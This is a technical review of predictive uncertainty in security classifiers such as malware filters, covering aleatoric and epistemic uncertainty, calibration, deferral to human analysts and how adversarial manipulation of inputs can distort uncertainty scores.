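# Predictive uncertainty in security-sensitive classifiers: task noise, adversarial manipulation and deferral to humans

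## How classifiers report uncertainty, and what an attacker can change

Predictive uncertainty is a classifier's uncertainty about the label of a single input. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. In computer security, the classes are usually harmful and harmless, such as malware and ordinary software, intrusions and normal traffic, or abusive posts and other posts. Most of these classifiers output probabilities along with the label, and operators use the probabilities to let software handle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. This works only if the probabilities show which cases are doubtful, and in security the person who supplies the input often has an interest in influencing them.

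A filter for Windows programs can block a file when the probability of malware is high, allow it when the probability is low, and send anything in between to an analyst. Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts*, describe a hypothetical ransomware variant, disguised in a way the training data did not include, that such a filter rates 55% benign and 45% malware. A rule that always picks the more likely class would let the file run, but this filter holds it for an analyst, who can reverse-engineer the code, run it in a sandbox (an isolated machine where it can do no damage) or leave it in quarantine.

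A file can score 55/45 because it has features that harmless and malicious programs share, or because files of its kind were rare in the training data. Its author may also have modified it until it got that score, though a sensible author would keep modifying it until the score was outside the review band.

Statisticians call the first two aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, or task noise, would remain even with unlimited training data, because the same features occur with different labels. The standard example in *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) is a coin toss. Packed software is an example from security. Packing compresses or scrambles a program's code; malware authors do it to evade detection, and legitimate vendors do it to protect their intellectual property. If a harmful and a harmless packed file produce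 identical measurements, more labelled files will only confirm that both labels occur. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail: someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure as about a coin toss, but can find the answer in a dictionary. The filter has the same kind of uncertainty about a ransomware family that appeared after training, and enough labelled samples would resolve it.

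"Irreducible" here means irreducible given these features. The common EMBER feature set describes a Windows file by 2,381 numbers extracted without running it. Adding a record of what each file does in a sandbox may make it possible to distinguish two files that were indistinguishable before. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra features tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, since the larger model needs more data to fit.

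### Where the scores come from

A neural network classifier produces one raw number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Two logits only 0.2 apart give the ransomware file its 0.55 and 0.45. The simplest confidence score is the larger of the two, the maximum softmax probability. Entropy takes in the whole distribution,

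$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

and runs from zero, when one class has probability 1, to $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats when two classes are equally likely. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms; in base 2 the same maximum is 1 bit.) The ransomware file comes out at 0.688, about as doubtful as a file can be. With two classes the two scores always put files in the same order. With three they can differ: the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) share a maximum of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040.

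Both scores take almost no extra computation, since the network has already computed the probabilities. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say they capture only aleatoric uncertainty. Training produces one set of weights, and the softmax output gives the class probabilities under those weights. It does not reflect how many other sets of weights would have fitted the data equally well. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the maximum softmax probability to detect errors and unfamiliar inputs. It also reported the average probability on wrong answers, to show that the figure is misleading when read in isolation. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) raises a similar concern about malware, saying that a disguised file in a sparsely populated region of the feature space can be classified as benign with a probability above 99%. The paper offers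 this as motivation and does not measure it at that point. The mechanism is plausible, because with a linear decision boundary the gap between the logits grows with an input's distance from the boundary, whether or not there are training data nearby.

Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires more than one candidate model. In a deep ensemble, the developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and runs all of them on the new file. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and leaving it on at prediction time makes each pass a slightly different model, so a few dozen passes give a few dozen sets of probabilities. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, note that developers can also add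 dropout to a network that is already trained, and that ensembles can outperform Monte Carlo dropout. An ensemble of $M$ networks requires $M$ rounds of training and $M$ passes per file, while dropout requires one round of training and as many passes as the operator chooses.

The usual way to read such a set of predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ is to split its entropy in two:

$$\underbrace{H\Big[\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_i H[p_i]}_{\text{expected entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

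The left side of the equation is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Expected entropy is the average of the members' own entropies. It measures the uncertainty within individual members and serves as the aleatoric part. Mutual information is the difference between these two entropies and serves as the epistemic part. It measures how much knowing the true label would reduce uncertainty about which member is right, and it is zero exactly when all members output the same probabilities.

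Suppose two ensembles both average 50/50 on a file. In the first, every member outputs 0.5, so the total entropy and the expected entropy are both 0.693 nats and the mutual information is 0. In the second, half the members output 0.99 for malware and half output 0.01. Each member alone has an entropy of about 0.056, so mutual information makes up the other 0.637. More training data of the same sort should help the second ensemble a good deal but the first not at all. A filter with a threshold on total entropy would refer the file in both cases, while one with a threshold on mutual information would refer it only when the members disagree. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) calls total entropy the most widely accepted measure of predictive uncertainty, but records disputes over it and its two parts. Terminology also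 varies between papers. Yumlembam and colleagues call mutual information "knowledge uncertainty", while Ledda and colleagues class entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the members' predictions as epistemic.

Running many models is expensive, and Dirichlet outputs, also called evidential, are an attempt to get the same information from one. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. Together these define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the $\alpha_k$ and works rather like a count of evidence. The expected entropy has a closed form,

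$$-\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\big),$$

with $\psi$ the digamma function, a standard function that any numerical library provides. Outputs of (1, 1) and (100, 100) both mean 50/50. For (1, 1) the formula gives an expected entropy of 0.500, which leaves 0.193 nats of mutual information; for (100, 100) it gives 0.691 and leaves 0.002. One pass thus yields both kinds of uncertainty.

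With Dirichlet models, the greater difficulty is in training. Yumlembam and colleagues tested prior networks, a type of Dirichlet model that learns to output a flat distribution on unfamiliar inputs and so needs such inputs during training. Because nobody has next year's malware to train on, they substituted samples altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which causes misclassification with small changes. Ensembles still did better once the data shifted, and they suspect this is because prior networks depend on out-of-distribution examples. The most common way to train Dirichlet models penalises the predicted distribution by its expected loss on observed labels. Hüllermeier (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, reports a proof that no loss of this form guarantees that the reported epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. Prior networks use a different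 loss, which pulls the output towards a target distribution. The designer chooses how concentrated that target is, so the "evidence" these networks report depends partly on that choice.

Gaussian processes come at the matter from the data. The method treats the unknown function itself as random and narrows it down with training examples, using a kernel $k(x, x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. For a numerical output with noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the predictive variance at a new input $x_q$ is

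$$\sigma^2 = k(x_q,x_q) + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 - K(x_q,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I\big)^{-1} K(X,x_q),$$

where $X$ stands for the training inputs, $K$ for the kernel values between the inputs in its brackets, and $I$ for the identity matrix. The subtracted term is large when $x_q$ resembles the training inputs and zero when it resembles none of them. With a single training example, a kernel equal to 1 for identical inputs and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance is 1.1 far away from the example and 0.19 right on top of it. The noise term is the aleatoric part; what remains, 1.0 far away and 0.09 close by, is epistemic. This is the cleanest separation any of these methods offers, provided the kernel and the noise level are right. Classification spoils some of the neatness, because a link function has to turn the numerical output into probabilities and the exact calculation no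 longer goes through. The larger obstacle is the matrix inverse. EMBER holds 1.55 million files, and a matrix with a row and a column for every file would have about 2.4 trillion entries.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) estimates uncertainty in a single pass through the network. It learns one centre per class in the network's internal feature space, assigns an input to the nearest centre and reports the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. An input far from every centre is unlike the training data, so the distance serves as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. The distance is less suited to measuring task noise, because an input between two neighbouring centres can be close to both and receive a low uncertainty score.

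### From a score to a decision

An operator needs a threshold to act on any of these scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a classifier $h$ paired with a confidence score $g$. The system outputs $h(x)$ when $g(x)$ is at least the threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. An abstention that hands the case to a person is a deferral.

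Review capacity often determines the threshold, regardless of which threshold would be optimal. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) considers a filter for Android apps with a target of 400 referrals a month. At the start of each month, the threshold is reset to the value that would have produced 400 referrals a month over the previous six months. This uses no labels, which is realistic because a deployed filter rarely gets the true labels of the files it lets through.

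Two numbers describe the result. For $n$ inputs, of which $A$ is the set the system accepts,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A|}{n}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{number of errors in } A}{|A|}.$$

Suppose a filter misclassifies 80 of 1,000 files and refers the 100 it is least confident about. If 30 of the errors are among those 100, coverage is 90% and selective risk is 50/900, or 5.6%. Referring 100 files at random would leave selective risk at about 8%. Varying the confidence threshold traces a risk–coverage curve. Herzog and colleagues summarise it by the area between it and the curve for a perfect ordering, which ranks every correct prediction above every error. Errors near the top of the confidence ranking, which they describe as silent to the rejection mechanism, add most to this area because the filter accepts them at almost any threshold.

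Nothing in those definitions requires the score to be an honest probability. Calibration does. A classifier is calibrated if, of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|,$$

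where $\text{acc}(B_b)$ is the share of correct predictions in bin $b$ and $\text{conf}(B_b)$ their average confidence. Published values deserve some reserve. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, note that without further assumptions no method can estimate the true quantity with guaranteed accuracy, and that the binned versions are approximations.

A low ECE is weak evidence that the right files will reach the analyst. Suppose a stream of apps has nine harmless ones for every malicious one, as in Herzog and colleagues' main dataset, and a filter labels every app harmless with confidence 0.9. The filter is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but it misses all the malware. Because every app has the same score, no threshold can single out the mistakes. By contrast, a classifier that makes 900 correct predictions at confidence 0.65 and 100 wrong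 ones at 0.55 has a very poor ECE of 0.37, using bins a tenth wide, yet referring the 100 lowest scores to the analyst removes every error. Exact calibration at each confidence level would rank groups of predictions correctly by accuracy, but it would not guarantee any spread in the scores.

Temperature scaling, the standard repair, divides all logits by a constant $T$ that the developer tunes on held-out data. With two classes, this leaves the order of the files unchanged. With more classes, it can change the order slightly, and Rabanser and Papernot measured how much that helps on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved ECE for all three networks they tried but left the shortfall against a perfect ordering largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced that shortfall most, because averaging over members changes the order.

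Some evidence seems to conflict with this. Yumlembam and colleagues report that calibrating their malware classifiers reduced the number of wrong predictions the filter accepted. Both findings can be right, because when calibration shrinks the confidences, fewer files clear a fixed cut-off of 0.9 even though their ranking is unchanged. Part of the gain may therefore be due to lower coverage. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) is harder to reconcile. Across 25 clinical conditions, the worse a model's calibration on patients who had the condition, the less it gained from rejecting low-confidence cases. But this result concerns calibration on the rarer class, and an overall average can hide poor calibration there, as it does for the filter that labels everything harmless.

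Researchers therefore tend to report ranking separately, often as the AUROC for errors, which is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A score that does not separate the two at all has an AUROC of 0.5. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 image classifiers, treats AUROC and ECE as separate properties. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), on sentiment analysis, ECE ranged from about 3 to 10 percentage points across the main datasets and the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.82. The same paper also tests whether acting on the selected cases improves the final decision, which neither number measures.

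In security data, the predictions ranked as most certain can be wrong more often than average. CADE, a detector of unfamiliar malware, scores an app by its distance from the nearest class centre, on the assumption that errors lie far from the centres. In Herzog and colleagues' test, the 1% of apps with the smallest distances had an error rate of 16.8%, about twice the rate for apps picked at random. When the same predictions were ranked by softmax probability, the most confident 1% had an error rate of 9.5%, still no better than random selection.

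### The attacker's side

Herzog and colleagues assume that data drift naturally, as malware evolves and harmless apps are updated. A threat model for deliberate manipulation must specify what the attacker knows and wants, and how much of the input they can change.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can calculate how each feature changes the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting scores, or just the decisions. An attacker without either kind of access can train a substitute model on similar data and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the target. *FRAME* (2025), a scheme for rating the risks of attacks on machine learning, draws these distinctions for poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training process, but they apply equally to the attackers considered here, who only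 alter inputs to a finished model. A malware author with a copy of the security product seems to have at least black-box access to its decisions. A review band makes those decisions more informative, because a file that neither runs nor triggers an alarm has evidently fallen within the band. An attack is adaptive if its designer knows about the defence and plans around it, and a defence that has faced only non-adaptive attacks has been tested only weakly.

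The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much an attacker can change the input. If the attacker adds $\delta$, it must satisfy $\|\delta\|_p < \varepsilon$. Under the most common choice, $p = \infty$, each feature must change by less than $\varepsilon$. This limit is a reasonable proxy for whether a person would notice a change to an image, but it suits programs less well, because a malware author can change how a file looks as long as it still works. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* accordingly describes evasion as any transformation that preserves the malicious behaviour, with no limit on size.

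As for aims, the classic one is a wrong label, and an input altered to cause it is an adversarial example. The attacker looks for the $\delta$ within budget that most increases the classifier's loss. Ledda and colleagues put the uncertainty score $U$ in the place of the loss:

$$\min_\delta\; \gamma\, U(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p < \varepsilon$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives an over-confidence attack, which lowers the reported uncertainty, and $\gamma = -1$ gives an under-confidence attack, which raises it. Either attack may leave the label unchanged. Because no ground truth exists for uncertainty, Ledda and colleagues define an attack's success statistically, by how much it weakens the association between high uncertainty and error.

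White-box attackers can use the same search procedure for all three aims. The fast gradient sign method computes whether a small increase in each feature would raise or lower the target quantity, then moves every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that helps the attacker. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps and brings the result back inside the budget after each one. Tiny budgets can suffice because small changes to many features add up. Suppose the Windows filter were a linear model on EMBER's 2,381 features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with weights averaging 0.05 in absolute value. Moving every feature by $\varepsilon$ would then shift the gap between the logits by about $119\,\varepsilon$. Taking the ransomware file from 55% benign to 95% means increasing the gap from 0.2 to 2.94, which requires moving each feature by only 0.023 of a standard deviation.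 This figure is only illustrative, because real attackers cannot set all 2,381 features at will and real filters are seldom linear.

In that example, the filter already leaned towards benign, and only the file's place in the review band protected the network. An over-confidence attack removes that protection without changing the label, which suggests that malware the filter gets slightly wrong is more useful to an attacker than malware it gets right. If the filter labels the malware correctly, the attacker can look for a change that produces both the wrong class and low uncertainty.

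Security engineers classify harms by the property they damage. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems* (2024) gives the usual definitions for machine learning, in which integrity violations make outputs inaccurate or unreliable, and availability attacks degrade the service or use up its resources. Ledda and colleagues class over-confidence attacks as integrity violations because they make wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs appear reliable. Their example is a police crowd-counting system that undercounts in poor light. The undercount is tolerable as long as the system flags the poor light, but becomes dangerous if an attacker suppresses the flag. Under-confidence attacks affect availability. If routine scans are marked uncertain, a doctor either has to recheck them all or stops looking at the marks. The malware filter can refer only 400 files a month to the analyst,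 so every harmless file that an attacker makes look uncertain takes the place of one that needed review.

The choice of score determines what the attacker has to achieve. To lower total entropy, the attacker must make the averaged prediction confident, whereas lowering mutual information only requires the ensemble members to agree, even if they all predict 50/50. When the score is based on distance to class centres, an attack on the label may also lower the uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues point out that in DUQ such an attack moves the input towards the wrong centre, which reduces the reported uncertainty. Scores from Bayesian networks, which use a distribution over the weights, can also be manipulated. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), small changes to images shifted these networks' uncertainty so much that it was no longer useful for separating familiar from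 unfamiliar inputs.

All of this assumes that whoever runs the classifier wants its uncertainty to be accurate. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes an institution that instead modifies the training loss so that its model reports low confidence for a chosen group of people while staying accurate overall. The institution can then turn them away in the name of caution. Limiting what applicants can change in the input does not prevent this, because the manipulation is in the model. The paper proposes a cryptographic audit of the model's calibration as a remedy.

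## Theory: whether task noise and manipulation can be told apart

An analyst who opens a file from the review band wants to know why it is there. If harmless and malicious programs share its features, the next step is to measure something else about the file. If someone altered the file until it scored 55/45, the analyst should also check the sender and other files from the same source. There are good arguments that an analyst cannot distinguish these cases using the score alone. Each argument has a gap, though, and a defender who knows more than the score can sometimes use that gap to tell the cases apart.

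### What adversarial training does to the score

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples: the developer trains the model on inputs altered to be as damaging as possible to its current version. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, work out what a two-class model should output after such training. Consider all the files that share one feature vector. Let $z$ be the proportion of them that are malicious, and $\alpha$ the probability of malware that the model outputs for them. In ordinary training, the average loss on these files is

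$$-z\ln\alpha-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha),$$

which is lowest at $\alpha=z$. With enough data, then, the model outputs the true probability, and whatever entropy remains is task noise.

In adversarial training, the developer alters each file before computing the loss. A malicious file moves towards benign, so the probability of its true class falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\beta$. A benign file moves the other way, and the probability of its true class falls from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\beta$. The quantity $\beta$ is the attacker's reach, the largest change in the output that an alteration within the budget can cause. The loss becomes

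$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-\beta}=\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha=z-\beta(2z-1).$$

The same result in another form is $\alpha-\tfrac12=(1-2\beta)(z-\tfrac12)$: the output moves towards 50/50, and it moves further when the attacker's reach is greater.

Suppose 95% of the files with some feature vector are malicious and the reach is 0.30. The model outputs $0.95-0.30\times0.90=0.68$. It also outputs 0.68 for a feature vector where 68% of the files are malicious and the reach is zero. Both outputs have an entropy of 0.627 nats, although the task noise in the 95% case is only 0.199 nats. Any true probability from 0.68 to 1 can produce an output of 0.68, given a matching reach between 0 and 0.32. When the true probability is 1, there is no task noise, and all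 the reported uncertainty is an allowance for attack.

The $\beta$ in this formula describes what an attacker could do to files of this kind. It does not depend on whether anyone has altered the file the analyst is examining, so the trained score mixes task noise with vulnerability. An actual attack shifts the score further. An attacker with the same reach who alters the file that scored 0.68 can lower the output to 0.38 or raise it to 0.98.

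The derivation depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that data are unlimited, so no epistemic uncertainty is left, and that training has reached an equilibrium where any update that removes one weakness opens another. It also assumes that an altered file keeps the class probabilities of the original, and that $\beta$ stays fixed while $\alpha$ varies, even though the purpose of adversarial training is to reduce $\beta$. The paper's only stated condition on $\beta$ is that it be at least zero, but $\beta$ must also be below one half, because the loss contains the logarithm of $\alpha-\beta$, which equals $z(1-2\beta)$ at the solution.

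The assumption that matters most for security is that both classes share one $\beta$. Ledda and colleagues take the larger of the two reaches as a worst case, but in practice it is mostly the malicious side that disguises its files. Repeating the calculation with separate reaches $\beta_M$ for malicious and $\beta_B$ for benign files gives

$$\alpha=z+\beta_M-z(\beta_M+\beta_B).$$

With $\beta_M=0.30$ and $\beta_B=0$, a true malware probability of 0.95 produces an output of 0.965, and a true probability of 0.20 produces 0.44. Outputs now move towards malware instead of towards 50/50, and the 0.95 case becomes slightly too certain. Ledda and colleagues prove that entropy cannot fall with a common $\beta$, and they test this theorem on published robust models. Either way, the output still mixes task noise with manipulation, since a true probability of 0.44 with no attacker also gives 0.44.

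A defender can partly separate task noise from manipulation. In the common-$\beta$ case the formula inverts to $z=(\alpha-\beta)/(1-2\beta)$, and a developer who has the model can estimate $\beta$ by attacking the file and measuring how far the output moves. If the output is 0.68 and the measured $\beta$ is 0.30, the formula recovers the true $z$ of 0.95. If the search for the worst alteration finds a shift of only 0.25, the estimate drops to 0.86, so a weak search leads the developer to overestimate the task noise. The method also works only if the file is still in its original state, which is what the analyst wanted to find out.

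### Overlap that attackers create

Attackers can also create task noise. Suppose one feature vector occurs in 99 benign files and 1 malicious file. The true probability of malware given those features is 1%, with an entropy of 0.056 nats. Malware authors then rewrite 99 more malicious files so that their features match exactly. This makes 100 of the 199 files malicious, which raises the probability to just over 50% and the entropy to 0.693 nats, almost the maximum for two classes. More data with the same features would not reduce this uncertainty, and a perfectly calibrated model should output a probability near 50%.

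Until the developer retrains the filter, it gives all 199 files a 1% probability of malware and lets them through, so the manipulation appears as confident error. After retraining, it gives them about 50% and sends them all to the analyst, including the 99 harmless ones. The members of a retrained ensemble would agree on 50%, so their mutual information would be near zero and the usual decomposition would attribute all the uncertainty to task noise. That describes the data correctly, but it gives the analyst no sign that somebody produced the noise on purpose.

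In 2002, Wagner and Soto described attacks of this kind, which they called mimicry attacks, on intrusion detectors that monitor the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. An attacker can pad a harmful sequence with requests that have no effect until the whole sequence resembles normal activity. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled a similar problem in spam filtering as a game. Their spammer loses some utility for each feature changed, and changes a message only if getting it past the filter is worth more than the total loss. The filter's designer anticipates this response.

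Attackers cannot create overlap wherever they like, because a malicious program has to match benign ones on every feature the filter uses and still do its harmful work. A defender can make this harder by measuring a new feature. If a sandbox run shows that the 100 malicious files encrypt documents and the 99 benign ones do not, that feature separates the classes and removes the noise.

Some new features help for longer than others. Attackers can easily change ransomware's file size, so a filter that relied on it would soon be back at 50%. Encryption is a more lasting feature because ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files, although it can delay doing so until it has left the sandbox.

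### When attackers choose their scores

A defender might instead compare how often a score occurs under attack with how often it occurs in normal use. Let $q(s)$ be the probability of score $s$ among attacked files and $p(s)$ its probability among ordinary ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector that sees only the score can catch more attacks at the same rate of false alarms than one based on the ratio $q(s)/p(s)$, but the attacker can influence $q$.

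The following invented figures show the share of files in three bands of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty | Ordinary files | Careless attacker | Attacker who can reach any band | Attacker with 40% of files stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 10% | 90% | 56.25% |
| Middle | 6% | 20% | 6% | 3.75% |
| High | 4% | 70% | 4% | 40% |

Flagging the high band catches 70% of the careless attacker's files and wrongly flags 4% of ordinary files, so a high score is 17.5 times as common under attack as in normal use. If one file in a thousand is an attack, though, only about 1.7% of the flagged files are attacks. The attacker who can reach any band copies the distribution of scores for ordinary files. The ratio is then 1 in every band, and flagging the high band catches 4% of attacks, the same as flagging 4% of files at random.

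An attacker with a single file doesn't need to copy the distribution and can simply aim for the low band, where most ordinary files are. Copying the distribution helps when the defender looks at files in batches. If 100 files from one sender all score low, the defender has reason to be suspicious, because 100 independent ordinary files would all score low only about once in 38,000 times. Researchers have already built attacks with this in mind. Ledda and colleagues describe one by Obadinma and colleagues that gives each input a randomly chosen target confidence. It does less damage than always pushing confidence in the worst direction, but the resulting confidences look more natural.

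How freely the attacker can choose $q$ depends first on the perturbation budget. Ledda and colleagues define an input's uncertainty span as the range of uncertainty values that an attacker can reach from it, and they find the ends of the range by running an over-confidence and an under-confidence attack. For images, where inputs and outputs vary continuously, the attacker can also reach every value in between, but for programs there may be gaps because many features change only in whole steps. In the last column of the table, 40% of the malicious files have a span entirely within the high band. Whatever the attacker does with the rest, high scores remain at least ten times as common under attack as in normal use, and the detector still catches at least 40% of attacks.

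To imitate the scores of ordinary files, an attacker must also know roughly what those scores are, which requires access to the model or a good substitute for it. Finally, the defender may look at more than the score. An attacker who has matched the distribution of scores may not have matched the combination of score, sender, time of arrival and behaviour, some of which the attacker cannot control. Adding such evidence can never make the best possible detector worse, so an attack may be detectable by other means even when the ratio for the score alone is 1.

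### Models without adversarial examples

On the other side, Gal and Smith (2018) prove in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that a Bayesian neural network cannot have adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. First, it must classify its training data perfectly, and its predictions must not change under any transformation that leaves the label unchanged. Second, its epistemic uncertainty must be high everywhere away from the training data and all their transformed versions.

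In the proof, a prediction is confident if it gives some class a probability above 0.9. Because the output varies continuously with the input, each training point has a ball around it in which the model stays confident of the same class. Outside all of these balls, the condition on uncertainty requires mutual information above 0.325 nats, the entropy of a 90/10 prediction. Total entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so no prediction there can be confident. A manipulated input is therefore either inside a ball, where the label holds, or outside all of them, where the model is not confident.

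The invariance condition rules out a trivial solution, in which the model rejects everything it has not seen. In Gal and Smith's example, the two classes are concentric spheres. A model whose output does not change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every other point on them. For programs, the corresponding transformations are all the rewritings that preserve behaviour, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

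Gal and Smith also assume that no training input has both labels, which rules out task noise. The feature vector with 99 benign and 100 malicious files breaks this assumption. They suggest relaxing it by using mutual information instead of entropy, but the copied malware has low mutual information, so the model would treat it as ordinary task noise. The proof also assumes that every input inside a ball has the same label as the training point at its centre. A malicious program with features close enough to those of a benign training file would therefore count as correctly classified when labelled benign, and a filter would let it run.

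Outside the balls, the idealised model is uncertain about both disguised malware and innocent programs of a new kind. It would prevent many confident mistakes by a filter, but it would not show the analyst whether an attacker caused the uncertainty. The theorem also does not protect against under-confidence attacks, because anyone who can move a harmless file outside the balls can make the model uncertain about it.

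Gal and Smith say that they do not prove such a model exists. They approximated one with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of drawing network weights from the distribution that the training data imply. They then built a synthetic set of handwritten digits for which they could calculate each image's probability, and mutual information was indeed higher for improbable images.

They then attacked the Bayesian network and an ordinary one, and compared the results with random noise of the same size. With a maximum change of 0.1, the attack changed 14% of the Bayesian network's labels and noise changed 10%; for the ordinary network the figures were 52% and 3%. With a maximum change of 0.2, the attack changed 32% of the Bayesian network's labels and noise changed 23%, while the attack changed 97% of the ordinary network's labels. The average entropy of the attacked images at that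 size was 0.59 for the Bayesian network and 0.03 for the ordinary one, which gave its wrong answers almost all of the probability. These results are evidence for the theory, but the attack was designed only to change labels, not to keep the uncertainty low.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is more accurate than dropout but too slow for large datasets, so most developers would use something like dropout. On real handwritten digits, Gal and Smith found "holes" in the dropout uncertainty, regions far from the training data where mutual information fell to zero under dropout but not under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They used these holes in an attack that needs only the model's confidence. They laid a grid over a two-dimensional map of the images, queried the model at each grid point, and picked the confident points furthest from any training image. The resulting images look like garbage, yet the model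 classifies them with high probability. An ensemble of dropout networks filled some of the holes. A malware author would find the attack harder, because the hole would have to contain a working program.

### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

An analyst cannot rely on aleatoric uncertainty to indicate task noise and epistemic uncertainty to indicate manipulation, because manipulation that copies features produces aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers also dispute whether the two kinds of uncertainty are well defined.

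Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty makes sense only relative to a setting, which consists of the features, the possible labels, the class of models and the distribution that generates the data. Changing the setting can turn one kind of uncertainty into the other. In security, a defender who adds a sandbox record changes the features, and an attacker who copies benign files changes the distribution.

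Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, finds that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more training data would remove, contradicts its usual measure, mutual information. In Young's construction, inputs come from two regions. All the training data come from the first, where labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes every label in the second. For an input in the second region, the mutual information is 0.693 nats and the aleatoric part is zero, because anyone who knew the bit would know the label. A single labelled example from the second region would reveal the bit, but data from the first contain no information about it. Mutual information therefore classes the uncertainty as epistemic, even though more training data from the first region would not reduce it.

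Young concludes that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on which data one can obtain, and gives bounds for less extreme cases. Suppose labels in the second region follow the bit 90% of the time, and one training example in a million comes from there. The epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.368 nats, and at least a quarter of it remains after 780,000 training examples. Ten labelled examples taken directly from the second region leave at most 0.006 nats. Similarly, when a malware family is rare in the training stream, a few samples labelled by an analyst can reduce uncertainty more than months of ordinary traffic.

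Young also doubts that disagreement within an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty. In one of the two training regimes the paper analyses, disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In the other, where the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, disagreement reflects their random starting weights, and the developer sets its scale.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further and call researchers' use of the division incoherent. Researchers have used "aleatoric" to mean the entropy of the training labels, the entropy of the evaluation labels, the entropy of a model's predictions after unlimited data, and the expected entropy of its current predictions. These are equal only in special cases. With malware, where experts dispute some labels, even the training and evaluation labels can differ.

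Their alternative defines uncertainty as the loss that the decision-maker expects, according to the model, from the best available action. With squared-error loss this is the variance, and with log loss it is the entropy. Suppose that blocking a harmless file incurs a loss of 1 and running malware incurs a loss of 20. If a file has a 1% probability of being malware, the best action is to allow it, with an expected loss of 0.20. If the probability is 95%, the best action is to block it, with an expected loss of 0.05. The first file is therefore more uncertain for this operator, even though its entropy is lower (0.056 nats, compared with 0.199).

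Bickford Smith and colleagues' way of splitting uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts also requires a learning method and a policy for gathering further data. Under this definition, mutual information only estimates how far entropy would fall with unlimited data, and the estimate is often poor when data are few. In simple simulations where they could compute the right answers, mutual information instead tracked how much information the next label would give about the model's parameters. If attackers supply some of the future data, the reducible part also depends on their behaviour.

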